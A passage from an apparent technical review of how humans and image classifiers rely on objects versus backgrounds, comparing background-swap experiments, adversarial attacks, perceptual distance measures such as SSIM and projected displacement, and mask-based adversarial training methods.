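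The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results. Fazlija and colleagues set theirs at 0.2 points on their rating scale, based on how much the average rating of real images varied when they repeatedly drew smaller groups from their participants. An experimenter could do the same with naming accuracy on clean photographs. A margin of five percentage points would mean accepting that one person in twenty no longer names the object, which seems to be about the largest loss consistent with a claim of "preserved identity".

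### Repeated people and photographs

The 1,200 answers in a condition are not independent, because they come from 60 photographs with 20 answers each, and from people who each answer three or four times. If one bear is a silhouette that disappears against a darkened sky, all 20 people who see it may fail for the same reason.

Davenport and Potter tested their 14-point difference twice, first treating people as the random sample and then pictures. The F values of 14.73 and 5.55 imply standard errors of about 3.6 and 5.9 points, so the evidence that the difference generalizes to other people was considerably stronger than the evidence that it generalizes to other objects and scenes. When participants had to report both the object and the background, the effect on object reports was no longer significant across pictures (p = 0.09).

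In the imagined experiment, the loss from a background change would vary between photographs. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true loss, in percentage points, the standard error becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{0.89^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{60}}$$

With $\tau = 15$, the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 0.89. The 90% interval runs from about −1.6 to 5.6, so the equivalence test fails even though the average loss is still 2 points. A value of 15 is plausible, because a single photograph that went from perfect recognition to none, with the other 59 unaffected, would give a standard deviation of about 13.

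Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this, because even with unlimited answers to the same 60 photographs, the interval would extend to about 5.2. Spreading the same 1,200 answers over 120 photographs, with ten answers to each altered version, would lower the upper end to about 4.7, which is low enough to pass the test. To support a claim about photographs in general, an experimenter should therefore spend money on more photographs before more answers to each.

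Differences between people affect the comparison less, because everyone sees every condition, so someone who is generally bad at the task is bad at it in all of them. But some people may be more sensitive to background noise than others, perhaps because they view the pictures on a small screen. A mixed-effects model, such as the one Fazlija and colleagues fitted before their equivalence test, accounts for repeated measurements of both people and images. For this experiment, the model should let both overall accuracy and the effect of noise vary between people and between photographs.

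Even a successful equivalence test only shows that the changes make little difference on average, and an attacker can choose the photographs that work best. Twenty answers per stimulus are enough to look for pictures that differ from the average. If the true accuracy on a picture is 95%, the chance of five or more errors in 20 answers is about 0.3%, so fewer than one such picture would be expected among 60. Finding several would be a reason to repeat the test on those photographs with new participants, and to check whether they show silhouettes or low-contrast objects, which depend most on their surroundings.

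## How image classifiers depend on object and background

No one seems to have run the matched experiment on people, but researchers have run similar experiments on classifiers, which are easier to test because they can label hundreds of altered copies of a photograph without learning from them. The results seem to conflict. Some classifiers can often identify the class of an object that is missing from the picture, and can misidentify an object that is still there when its background is replaced. Yet when an attacker changes a few pixels, or spreads a small perturbation over the whole picture, changes to the object disrupt classification more than changes to the background.

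### Labels from pictures without the object

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made altered versions of the photographs. In one version, they cut out the rectangle containing the object and filled the hole with a repeated strip of background. Random guessing would score 11%. Classifiers trained on whole photographs in the nine classes scored between 41.5% and 45.7%, while classifiers trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes scored between 11.9% and 20.7%. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of the difference.

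A classifier trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, probably because the size of the filled box where the object was removed is related to the object's class. Some of the 40-odd per cent accuracy may therefore not come from the background.

Using the background when there is nothing else to go on is hardly a fault, since a person shown an empty coral reef would also guess "fish". A better test keeps the object and changes what is behind it. Xiao and colleagues cut out each object with GrabCut and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges, so the gap between them isolates the effect of a background that points to the wrong class. These are the results for two copies of ResNet-50:

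| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Pasted onto a background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Pasted onto a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Gap between the pasted versions | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background lowered the ImageNet-trained copy's accuracy by about 14 points, even when the new background suited the object. A mismatched background lowered it by only 6 more. If an experiment only compared images with swapped backgrounds to the original photographs, all 20 points would seem to come from the background.

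Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after ImageNet training and 13 to 22 points after nine-class training. Davenport and Potter's participants, who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, lost 14 points when the background didn't fit. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but on average these classifiers don't seem to lose much more than people who get only a glimpse. Because people can easily recognise most ImageNet objects, Xiao and colleagues conclude that their classifiers appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. That is plausible for people with time to look, but Xiao and colleagues did not test any people.

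They also estimate that about 35% of the photographs need their background for a correct answer. This counts every photograph that the classifier got right in its original form but wrong after they pasted the object onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from the pasting or from a misleading new background, so "need" is too strong.

### The worst background for each object

An attacker would look for the background that does the most harm. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class. The figure sounds as if almost any change of scene would fool the classifier, but it depends on how many backgrounds the attacker can try. With 450 test photographs per class, the other eight classes could supply up to 3,600. If each of those fooled the classifier on only one object in a thousand, independently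 of the others, the chance that at least one works on a given object would be

$$1 - 0.999^{3600} \approx 97\%$$

The classifier's errors are far from independent. The most effective insect background made it label 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds fooled it much less often. Trying all the insect backgrounds raised the share to 67%. A few backgrounds can therefore fool the classifier on many objects, which helps an attacker who has time for only a few attempts.

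An attacker can cause an error by changing only a small part of the background. The LaVAN attack of 2018, which produced Zhou and Firestone's photographs with noise in one corner, needs only a patch about 32 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The patch must add evidence for the wrong class, because it covers no part of the object and removes too little of the background for lost context to explain the error.

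### The same noise on each region

To compare the two regions, Moayeri and colleagues used their hand-drawn masks to add random noise to either the object or the background. They drew the noise for each pixel value from a normal distribution and clipped the result to the valid brightness range. They tested seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255, and repeated each test ten times. With about 5,000 test photographs, this gave each classifier about 350,000 trials with noise on the object and the same number with noise on the background.

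The difference in accuracy between the two conditions is hard to compare across classifiers. One that copes with almost any noise has little accuracy to lose in either condition, and one that fails at the slightest noise has little left. The researchers therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

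$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 0.6 with noise on the object and 0.8 with noise on the background. The average is 0.7. Two accuracies with that average can differ by at most 0.6, because the higher one cannot exceed 1 and the lower one would then be 0.4. RFS is the actual difference, 0.2, divided by this maximum, which gives 0.33. RFS ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, and negative when the reverse is true.

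When both accuracies are near 0 or 1, the division can turn a small difference between them into a large RFS. Accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99 give an RFS of 0.5, higher than in the example above, although the classifier hardly reacts to noise in either region. Interpreting an RFS therefore requires the two accuracies as well.

On average, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise on the object, as one would hope. The exceptions were more common for some classes than for others. Ships often suffered more from noise on the background, and the model saliency maps suggest why, since they highlighted water and coastline. For birds they highlighted branches and feeders. Vision transformers, a type of self-attention network, became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew. Ordinary convolutional networks of the ResNet family stayed about the same.

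Moayeri and colleagues found nearly identical trends when they matched the ℓ2 size of the noise instead, so the differences between classifiers don't depend on the choice of norm.

### Adversarial training and the background

The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than ResNets with ordinary training, and changing their ℓ2 training budget from 1 to 3 made little difference. Their low RFS is surprising because some earlier research had linked reliance on backgrounds to adversarial vulnerability.

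A low RFS doesn't by itself establish that a classifier relies on the background. It could also mean that noise anywhere ruins the classifier's answer. This is a real possibility here because the noise was so much larger than anything in the training. At the lowest level, noise over half of a 224 by 224 pixel picture has an ℓ2 size, before clipping, of about

$$\frac{30}{255}\sqrt{75{,}264} \approx 32$$

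which is more than ten times the larger training budget.

The robust ResNets also did badly in a test without noise, in which the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. These networks and SimCLR, which learns its image features without labels, lost the most accuracy. Davenport and Potter's participants, by contrast, named prominent objects best when there was no background. Xiao and colleagues included adversarially trained networks in their background swaps and found that this training did not help reduce the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds. Together, the three tests are fairly good evidence that adversarial training doesn't make a classifier rely mainly on the object, and the two from Moayeri and colleagues suggest that it increases the classifier's dependence on backgrounds.

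The reason is unclear. Resisting small perturbations may force a network to give up fine details such as fur and feathers, which mostly belong to the object, and to use large patches of colour instead, which are common in backgrounds such as sea and sky. The experiments don't test this explanation.

When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto backgrounds of random classes, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 percentage points, and the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds almost disappeared. But the network did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

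Saliency maps alone would not have shown the problem with the robust networks. Moayeri and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps, kept the pixels above half of the maximum, and measured their overlap with the object masks. The average overlap was similar for all the classifiers, despite their large differences in RFS, and the robust ResNets did comparatively well on some versions of the measure. The maps helped to find individual photographs in which a classifier used the water or the branch, but they were much less useful for deciding which of two classifiers depends more on backgrounds.

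### Attacks that work better on the object

If classifiers use backgrounds so much, one might expect the background to be a good place for an attack. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the smallest change possible, a single pixel of any colour. They did not use gradients. Their search started with 400 candidate pixels and colours, combined them at random into new candidates, and kept whichever lowered the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It ran for at most 100 rounds, and they confined it to the object, to the background or to neither. This table gives the share of images on which one pixel was enough:

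| Classifier | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Attacks restricted to the object succeeded almost as often as attacks that could change any pixel, while attacks restricted to the background succeeded about half as often or less. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images per network, enough to make the difference convincing. The ResNet-50 figures are based on only 13 successes on the object and 4 on the background.

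The search missed some working attacks. Changing three background pixels fooled the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 on 51.4% of images, but changing five fooled it on only 48.2%, even though the best five-pixel attack is at least as strong as the best three-pixel attack. Both the background and the object are therefore more vulnerable than the table shows.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used perturbations that cover the whole picture. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten slightly noisy copies, had 270 networks each produce a perturbation for every copy, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. A perturbation from one network looks like static, but the averages often showed a faint negative of the object. People who saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast increased, chose the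 right class out of 20 about 81% of the time.

The researchers then divided each average along the outline of the object, set every pixel change to the same size of 0.02 (about 5/255), and added one part at a time to the photograph. Four networks classified the results. (The paper calls the object part the "contour", but it includes everything inside the outline.)

| Perturbation added | Average accuracy |
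|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Background part | 60.6–69.0% |
| Object part | 32.2–37.0% |

The ranges cover three attack methods. With one of them, perturbing both the object and the background reduced accuracy to 13.2%. The object covered 0.83 times as much area as the background, so its perturbation had a slightly smaller ℓ2 size, yet it had the larger effect.

Menn and colleagues also scaled both parts of the perturbation up to 0.1, in a version without the noisy copies. Accuracy fell as low as 11.3% under the object part, but levelled off between 61.4% and 66.9% under the background part. This may understate how much backgrounds matter, because the researchers only strengthened a fixed pattern. An attacker could look for a more effective pattern by recomputing it at each step using the background alone. The dual-perturbation attack recomputes its pattern, and it reduced the accuracy of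 robust classifiers to below 10% with most of its budget in the background.

### How one classifier can give opposite results

These experiments measured different things, and a simple model shows how much that can matter. Suppose a classifier's score for "bear" is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The bear has 10,000 values, each with a weight of 2 or −2, and the background has 40,000 values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The attacker lowers the score by moving each value against the sign of its weight. With $w_i$ for the weights in a region, the score can change by these amounts:

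| Change | Effect on the score | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, by $r$ | $r\max\lvert w_i\rvert$ | $2r$ | $r$ |
| Every value, by up to ε (ℓ∞) | $\varepsilon\sum\lvert w_i\rvert$ | 20,000ε | 40,000ε |
| Total ℓ2 size of ε | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$ | 200ε | 200ε |
| Random noise with standard deviation σ | $\sigma\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$ (typical size) | 200σ | 200σ |

An attacker who can change only one value can shift the score more by changing the object, while an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can shift it more by changing the background. Under an ℓ2 budget or random noise, the two regions have equal effects. If the ℓ∞ budget were five times as large for the background as for the bear, an attacker could change the score by 200,000ε through the background, ten times as much as through the bear. The score depends weakly on many background values and strongly on fewer values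 on the bear, so these results don't require the classifier to depend more on the background overall.

The distinction between strong clues and many weak ones probably also applies to real classifiers, although they are not weighted sums. Wang and colleagues measured the strongest clues, which are mostly on the object. Xiao and colleagues replaced the whole background, so all of its weak clues could point to another class together. Random noise falls between these two cases because it affects every clue, but not in a common direction.

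Averaging over networks also favors features that the networks share. If all 270 networks had learned the same features of bears, such as ears and snouts, but each had learned different features of forests, the average would keep the perturbation of the bear and cancel most of the perturbation of the forest. It would then work poorly in the background of a new photograph, even if every network depended heavily on its own forest features. Averaging is a sensible way to find shared features, as Menn and colleagues wanted to do, but the result is weak evidence of how a single classifier would respond to an attack designed for it. It would be more informative to divide a perturbation made for one network into object and background parts and test each part on that same network.

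The finding about adversarial training is compatible with this because RFS compares classifiers with one another. A robust ResNet can depend on backgrounds more than an ordinary one does and still depend mostly on the object.

### Backgrounds from an image generator

Pasted objects have rough edges and noise looks artificial, so more recent experiments use image generators to draw a new background around the original object. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) finds the object with a segmentation model, captions the photograph with another model, and gives the mask and caption to a generator that fills in everything else. Changing the text changes the background. The adversarial version adjusts the generator's internal representation of the picture and the text over 30 steps to raise the loss of a ResNet-50.

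They tested seven ordinary classifiers and two families of vision-language models, CLIP and its successor EVA-CLIP, on 1,000 photographs. The vision-language models learn from captioned pictures and classify an image by finding the class name that matches it best. The table gives average accuracies. The "colour" and "texture" rows use whichever prompt of that type lowered accuracy the most.

| Background | Seven classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
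|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Generated from the class name | 94.7% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| Generated from the caption | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Colour | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Texture | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The classifiers' accuracy starts close to 100% because the photographs were selected from those these networks got right. Adversarial backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that guided the attack to 2.0%. The other six classifiers averaged only about 25%, even though the search did not use them, so the backgrounds don't just exploit a quirk of one network. EVA-CLIP did much better, at 64.2%, but the attack had not targeted it, so this result doesn't show how it would do against backgrounds designed to fool it.

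CLIP's accuracy rose when the generator worked from the class name, but a generator asked for "a picture of a dog" may well draw a kennel, or it may draw a second dog. The adversarial backgrounds have the same ambiguity, since the easiest way to make a classifier answer "cat" might be to put something like a cat behind the dog. That answer could then be partly right, as "bicycle" could be for a picture of a bird with a bicycle painted into the sky behind it. The main experiments had no human judges, so it is uncertain how many of the answers counted as errors people would also consider wrong.

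An editing program can also damage the object itself. When Malik and colleagues covered the backgrounds in pictures from an earlier method called LANCE, classifiers still did worse on the edited objects than on the originals. Part of the drop in performance that LANCE produced therefore came from changes to the objects. This check is simple and would be worth running on any set of generated backgrounds.

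Adversarially trained networks lost a good deal of accuracy on ordinary new backgrounds, consistent with the tests on grey backgrounds. But networks with more adversarial robustness did better on adversarial backgrounds. Training against pixel perturbations seems to help when someone has optimised the background against a similar network, but not when the background is merely unfamiliar. Networks that locate or outline objects also performed worse, but their performance fell less than that of classifiers. Their average precision, a standard score for finding objects, fell from 58.0 to 37.1 on adversarial backgrounds.

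In 2026, Formby and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted each onto one of ten scenes, including a desert, a beach and a city. A standard ResNet-18 scored 70.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 57.2% on the altered ones. It mistook a jay on a beach for a sea lion. Their own noise-masking network had a smaller drop, from 68.0% to 60.0%.

The 13-point drop is an upper estimate of the harm from the wrong scene, because the test had no version with suitable backgrounds pasted in, and in the 2020 experiment such pasting alone lowered one network's score by 14 points. The swapped pictures may also not show exactly the same objects as the ordinary test set. ResNet-18 is a small network with a design about ten years old, so its score shows that the weakness persists under standard training, but not how common it is in the best current systems. The 2024 CLIP results likewise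 don't show how common it is in the vision-language models people use now.

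## Robustness measures and training that weigh regions differently

Most robustness scores apply one norm budget to the whole image. If noise on a bear does more harm than the same noise on the forest behind it, one budget can't suit both regions. Researchers have proposed several replacements for the single budget, and some train classifiers with different budgets for different regions.

### Why one budget cannot fit every change

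In a simple example, a picture has two grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. The first shows a lamp and has a brightness of 0.8. The second shows the wall behind it and has a brightness of 0.5. People call the lamp "on" if its pixel is brighter than 0.5 and "off" otherwise, whatever the wall looks like.

Darkening the lamp by 0.35 makes it look switched off, while darkening the wall by 0.45 leaves the lamp looking switched on. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.45 allows both changes, a budget of 0.35 allows only the lamp change, which changes the label, and a budget of 0.25 allows neither. Any budget that allows the wall change also allows the lamp change, because the lamp change is smaller.

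The same can happen with photographs. In Tramèr and colleagues' goldfinch example, replacing the bird with a pineapple changed the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding invisible noise.

Separate regional budgets solve the lamp problem exactly. With a budget of 0.25 for the lamp and 0.5 for the wall, the attacker can do anything to the wall but can't switch the lamp off. Regional budgets work less well for photographs, because a single budget for the whole object treats a harmless blur and a repainted bill the same if the two changes are the same size. A large background budget also lets the attacker paint in a second object. Someone also has to choose the budgets, and Tong and colleagues chose theirs without human data.

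### Structural similarity

SSIM, the structural similarity index, is a formula that engineers use to judge how much a picture has deteriorated. It compares two pictures patch by patch. Suppose a patch has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its altered copy has mean $m'$ and standard deviation $s'$, and the covariance between the two is $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c_1+2mm'}{c_1+m^2+m'^2}\cdot\frac{c_2+2k}{c_2+s^2+s'^2}$$

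The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ only prevent division by very small numbers. The score for the whole picture is the average over its patches, and identical pictures score 1.

If the constants in the SSIM formula are ignored, a patch with a mean brightness of 100 out of 255 scores 0.98 after every pixel is brightened by 20. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 has about the same ℓ2 size, but it lowers the score to about 0.33 if the patch is smooth (a standard deviation of 10) and only to 0.95 if it is textured (a standard deviation of 60). SSIM therefore reproduces the finding that texture hides noise, which no ℓp norm does.

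The score doesn't account for which patches contain the object. If a bird fills 5% of the patches and an attacker replaces it with something unrelated, the score falls to about 0.95. Adding the grain from the example above to a smooth sky that fills half of the picture would lower the score to about 0.67, even though the bird is untouched. Requiring a score of at least 0.9 would therefore allow an attacker to replace the bird but not to add grain to the sky.

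Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, limited an attack with SSIM instead of a norm to see whether it would concentrate on the parts of a picture that matter for classification. SSIM is awkward to optimise as a whole, so they limited its two factors separately. In a test on a digit, the brightness limit made little difference, and they simplified the attack by holding the mean brightness fixed.

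The attacks targeted MobileNetV2, a small ImageNet classifier, and Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, marked the classifier's most influential pixels. Under the SSIM limit, 36% of the noticeably altered pixels fell in the influential region, compared with 13–20% for four attacks limited by norms. One of those four altered 98% of all pixels, and 16% of the pixels it altered were in the influential region, so that region must cover about 16% of the image. The norm-limited attacks therefore hit the influential region about as often as chance would, and the SSIM-limited attack hit it about twice as often.

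That still leaves almost two thirds of the altered pixels outside the region, so the paper's claim to have settled the matter "conclusively" is too strong. The attack also stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so some of the difference may come from stopping early if the other attacks always used their whole budget, as PGD normally does. The maps show what the classifier used, which may include the branch as well as the bird. Pochimireddy and colleagues judged the altered pictures by SSIM and a signal-to-noise formula, neither of which measures whether people would still give the original label.

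### Distances learned by neural networks

LPIPS and DreamSim compare two pictures by passing both through a neural network and measuring how much its internal responses differ. DreamSim's network was tuned on a large collection of human judgements about which pictures look alike, so it is more likely than SSIM to reflect what people see.

Looking alike is different from having the same label. Two finches of different species in the same pose may look more alike than one finch at noon and at dusk. A distance that perfectly matches people's similarity judgements could therefore be smaller for a change of species than for a change of light.

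Muthukumar and colleagues also point out practical problems with these distances. Attackers can fool them because they are neural networks. Doubling a perturbation doesn't double the distance, and the set of allowed pictures has an irregular shape, so an attack like PGD has no quick, exact way to bring a perturbation back within the limit. It is also unclear how to restrict such a distance to an object mask, whereas a norm can simply leave out the pixels outside the mask.

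### Projected displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues propose measuring how far a perturbation $\delta$ moves an image $x$ towards images of other classes. They call a direction unsafe if a long enough step along it changes the true label. For an unsafe direction $u$ of length 1, $g^*(x,u)$ is how far one can go from $x$ along $u$ before the label changes. The component of $\delta$ along $u$ is $\langle\delta,u\rangle$, and dividing it by $g^*(x,u)$ gives the fraction of the way to the new label. The score is the largest such fraction over all unsafe directions, with negative values counted as zero.

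A score below 1 then guarantees that the label stays the same, so a classifier can be stable for all such changes without making mistakes. But computing the exact score requires knowing the true label of every possible picture. In practice, the researchers use training pictures $\tilde x$ from other classes, 50 per class, and assume that the label changes halfway:

$$u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad g=\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2,\qquad \beta=\tfrac12$$

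$$d(x,\delta)=\max_u\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g}$$

The lamp picture is $x=(0.8,\,0.5)$. Let the only example of "off" be $\tilde x=(0.2,\,0.5)$, with the same wall. The difference is $(-0.6,\,0)$, so $u=(-1,\,0)$ and $g=0.3$.

- Darkening the lamp by 0.3 gives $0.3/0.3=1$, just at the limit.
- Darkening the wall by 0.3 gives 0.
- Brightening the lamp by 0.2 also gives 0, because it moves away from "off".

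The last result is an advantage over separate budgets, which treat brightening and darkening alike.

Now suppose the example of "off" also has a darker wall, $\tilde x=(0.2,\,0.1)$. The difference is $(-0.6,\,-0.4)$, with a length of 0.72. That gives $u\approx(-0.83,\,-0.55)$ and $g\approx0.36$, and darkening the wall by 0.3 now scores

$$\frac{0.3\times0.55}{0.36}\approx0.46$$

although the wall has nothing to do with the label. Darkening the lamp by 0.3 scores only 0.69. The measure treats every difference between the two pictures as part of the difference between the classes. It spares the background only if the examples happen to share it, and two ImageNet photographs almost never do.

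### How it compares on ImageNet

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 corruptions to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The corruptions came in 30 styles, including noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression and partial covering, each at five levels of severity. They counted all 150 as safe. They used the difference between two photographs with different labels as an unsafe change, which amounts to replacing the whole picture.

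No ℓ∞ limit separated the corruptions from the replacements, because many corruptions change some pixel by as much as a replacement does. A limit on either projected displacement or DreamSim could exclude the replacements and admit most of the corruptions. Severe weather and digital corruptions scored high on both measures. The measures differed mainly on blur and noise, which were less threatening under projected displacement than under DreamSim.

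The formula explains why noise scores low. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an ℓ2 size of about 78 in a 224 by 224 picture, but its component along any single direction is typically only about 0.2. If unrelated photographs are about 130 apart, $g$ is about 65, and even the largest score over some 50,000 directions would be around 0.01 before clipping. Fog fades a picture towards flat grey, which brings it closer to many other photographs.

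These low scores may not be right. The researchers assumed that the corruptions do not change the label, and supported this by inspecting examples themselves. They acknowledge that the most severe digital and weather corruptions remove most of the signal. Noise can also hide an object without making it resemble another class, and the measure is poorly suited to detecting this. The five participants in Borji's study recognised only 5% of small pictures under heavy random noise.

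The unsafe changes were also the easiest ones to catch, since the measure uses differences between whole photographs to define its directions. Smaller changes that alter people's labels are a harder test, and the measure probably fails it. The score can never exceed $\|\delta\|_2/g$. For the perturbations of ℓ2 size 30 that made Gaziv and colleagues' participants name a new animal, that is at most

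$$\frac{30}{0.5\times130}\approx0.46$$

if the nearest example is 130 away. To score 1, such a perturbation would have to point straight at an example no more than 60 away. With the recommended limit of 1, the measure would therefore class most or all of these perturbations as safe, even though people chose the intended new label 60% of the time. A smaller β would help, but choosing it would require human labels.

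### Adding a mask to the measure

The segmentation-weighted version counts only the pixels inside an object mask $a$:

$$d_S(x,a,\delta)=\max_u\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta[a],u[a]\rangle,0)}{g}$$

In the example of the lamp with a darker wall, any change to the wall now scores 0, as it should. Muthukumar and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph, where corrupting only the background scores 1.4 without the mask and 0 with it.

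If a change is confined to the object, the score should be the same with and without the mask, because the mask removes nothing from $\delta$. In the lamp example, darkening the lamp scores 0.69 either way. The paper's illustration, however, gives 0.68 without the mask and 1.78 with it. The program may also have recalculated the distance inside the mask, which would raise the lamp's score from 0.69 to 1, but the published definition doesn't include that step.

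The masks came from an earlier version of SAM, which the researchers prompted with the central pixel of each photograph. If the bird sits to one side, SAM may outline a branch or the sky instead. The bird then counts as background, and erasing it scores 0. The same mistake is less serious with separate budgets, because the background's limit would still apply to the bird.

The researchers also re-scored six robust ImageNet classifiers under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 25% under the norm alone, 32% when projected displacement was also limited, and 31% with the masked version. The other five gained between 7 and 14 points. Some increase was inevitable because the new limit only removes perturbations. The researchers ran the standard attack first and then shrank its output to fit the new limit, so an attack designed for that limit might succeed more often. They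 suggest that the masked and unmasked scores are close because adversarial perturbations often line up with the object. Since the ℓ∞ budget still applied everywhere, the test can't measure how accurate these classifiers would be under large background changes.

None of the replacements has been through the check that the single norm budget failed on digits, in which people label pictures near the limit:

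| Measure | Treats object and background differently | Human evidence behind it | Effect of a wrong mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One norm budget | no | labels, which contradict it for digits | none, as it uses no mask |
| Separate budgets | yes | none | missed parts of the object get the large budget |
| SSIM | no, only smooth and busy patches | judgements of image quality | none |
| LPIPS, DreamSim | only as far as the network has learned to | judgements of similarity | none |
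| Projected displacement | only if the examples do | the researchers' own inspection | none |
| The same with a mask | yes | the researchers' own inspection | missed parts get no limit at all |

### Training that protects the object

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. A common explanation is that small perturbations can alter some useful details, so a classifier that trains on perturbed pictures learns to ignore those details. Tong and colleagues' training allows much larger perturbations in the background than on the object. Redgrave and Czajka's salient-information-preserving training allows none in the important region. It computes an ordinary PGD perturbation with a budget of 8/255 and multiplies it by a mask that is 0 in that region and 1 elsewhere. If the region covers a bird's plumage, the plumage stays intact in every training picture, and the classifier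 can learn from it.

They used two kinds of mask. For CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, people had drawn the birds' outlines. The synthetic masks marked the pixels to which an adversarially trained network responded most strongly, and sometimes included things like a hummingbird feeder. At test time, the attacker could change any pixel. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on the birds:

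| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.2% | 44.0% | 20.9% | 5.6% |
| Protected region, human masks | 52.3% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Protected region, synthetic masks | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

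With human masks, the new training beat ordinary adversarial training in every column. Synthetic masks gave the best accuracy on clean pictures among the adversarially trained networks, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255 they fell 3 to 9 points below ordinary adversarial training in five of the study's six combinations of dataset and network. Redgrave and Czajka describe robustness at higher budgets as "comparable or improved", which is more favorable than these results support.

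Friendly adversarial training is the most informative comparison. It uses no masks and trains on the mildest perturbations that still fool the classifier. It did better than the human-mask version in every column, and again with a second network. Plausibly, both methods help because they weaken the training attack, and which pixels they spare matters less. Protecting a random region of the same size could test this, but the study has no such control.

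The human masks still produced much better robustness than the synthetic ones at 4/255 and 8/255. That may be because the human masks cover only the bird, or because the two kinds of mask protect different numbers of pixels. A mask that includes the feeder could also teach the classifier details of feeders that are useful for guessing "hummingbird" but easy for an attacker to change. The accompanying survey measured whether 330 people noticed perturbations, so it doesn't show which parts of a bird people need to see to name it.

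### Training that concentrates on the important pixels

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes pixel-reweighted adversarial training, or PART, which keeps the perturbation limit at 8/255 for the pixels that most influence the classifier and lowers it to 7/255 for the rest. The aim is to make the classifier rely more on the influential pixels.

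They started with an experiment on CIFAR-10, dividing each picture into quarters and training with a budget of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. When they moved the low budget from the bottom right to the top left, clean accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.0%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 46.8% to 47.7%. So the placement of a fixed total budget can matter, although this compares only two trained networks and doesn't show that the object caused the difference.

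PART finds the important pixels with Grad-CAM. An untrained classifier produces poor maps, so the first 20 of the 80 training rounds use ordinary adversarial training. These are the averages of three runs:

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PART | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 83.4% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.1% | 93.1% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
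| TinyImageNet | 43.5% | 44.9% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

The gains on clean pictures are small but larger than the variation between runs, and robustness hardly changes. An even lower outside budget raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness. Weakening the training attack anywhere in the image would be expected to do the same, so the comparison with a uniform 8/255 doesn't isolate the value of the map. A comparison with training that lowers the budget for the same number of randomly chosen pixels would isolate it.

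Redgrave and Czajka included PART in their own tests. Its clean accuracy was higher than that of ordinary adversarial training in three of six settings and lower in the other three. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it was less robust in five of the six. The two groups used different training settings, and their ordinary baselines for the same CIFAR-10 network differ by 13 points at that budget, so neither set of results is decisive.

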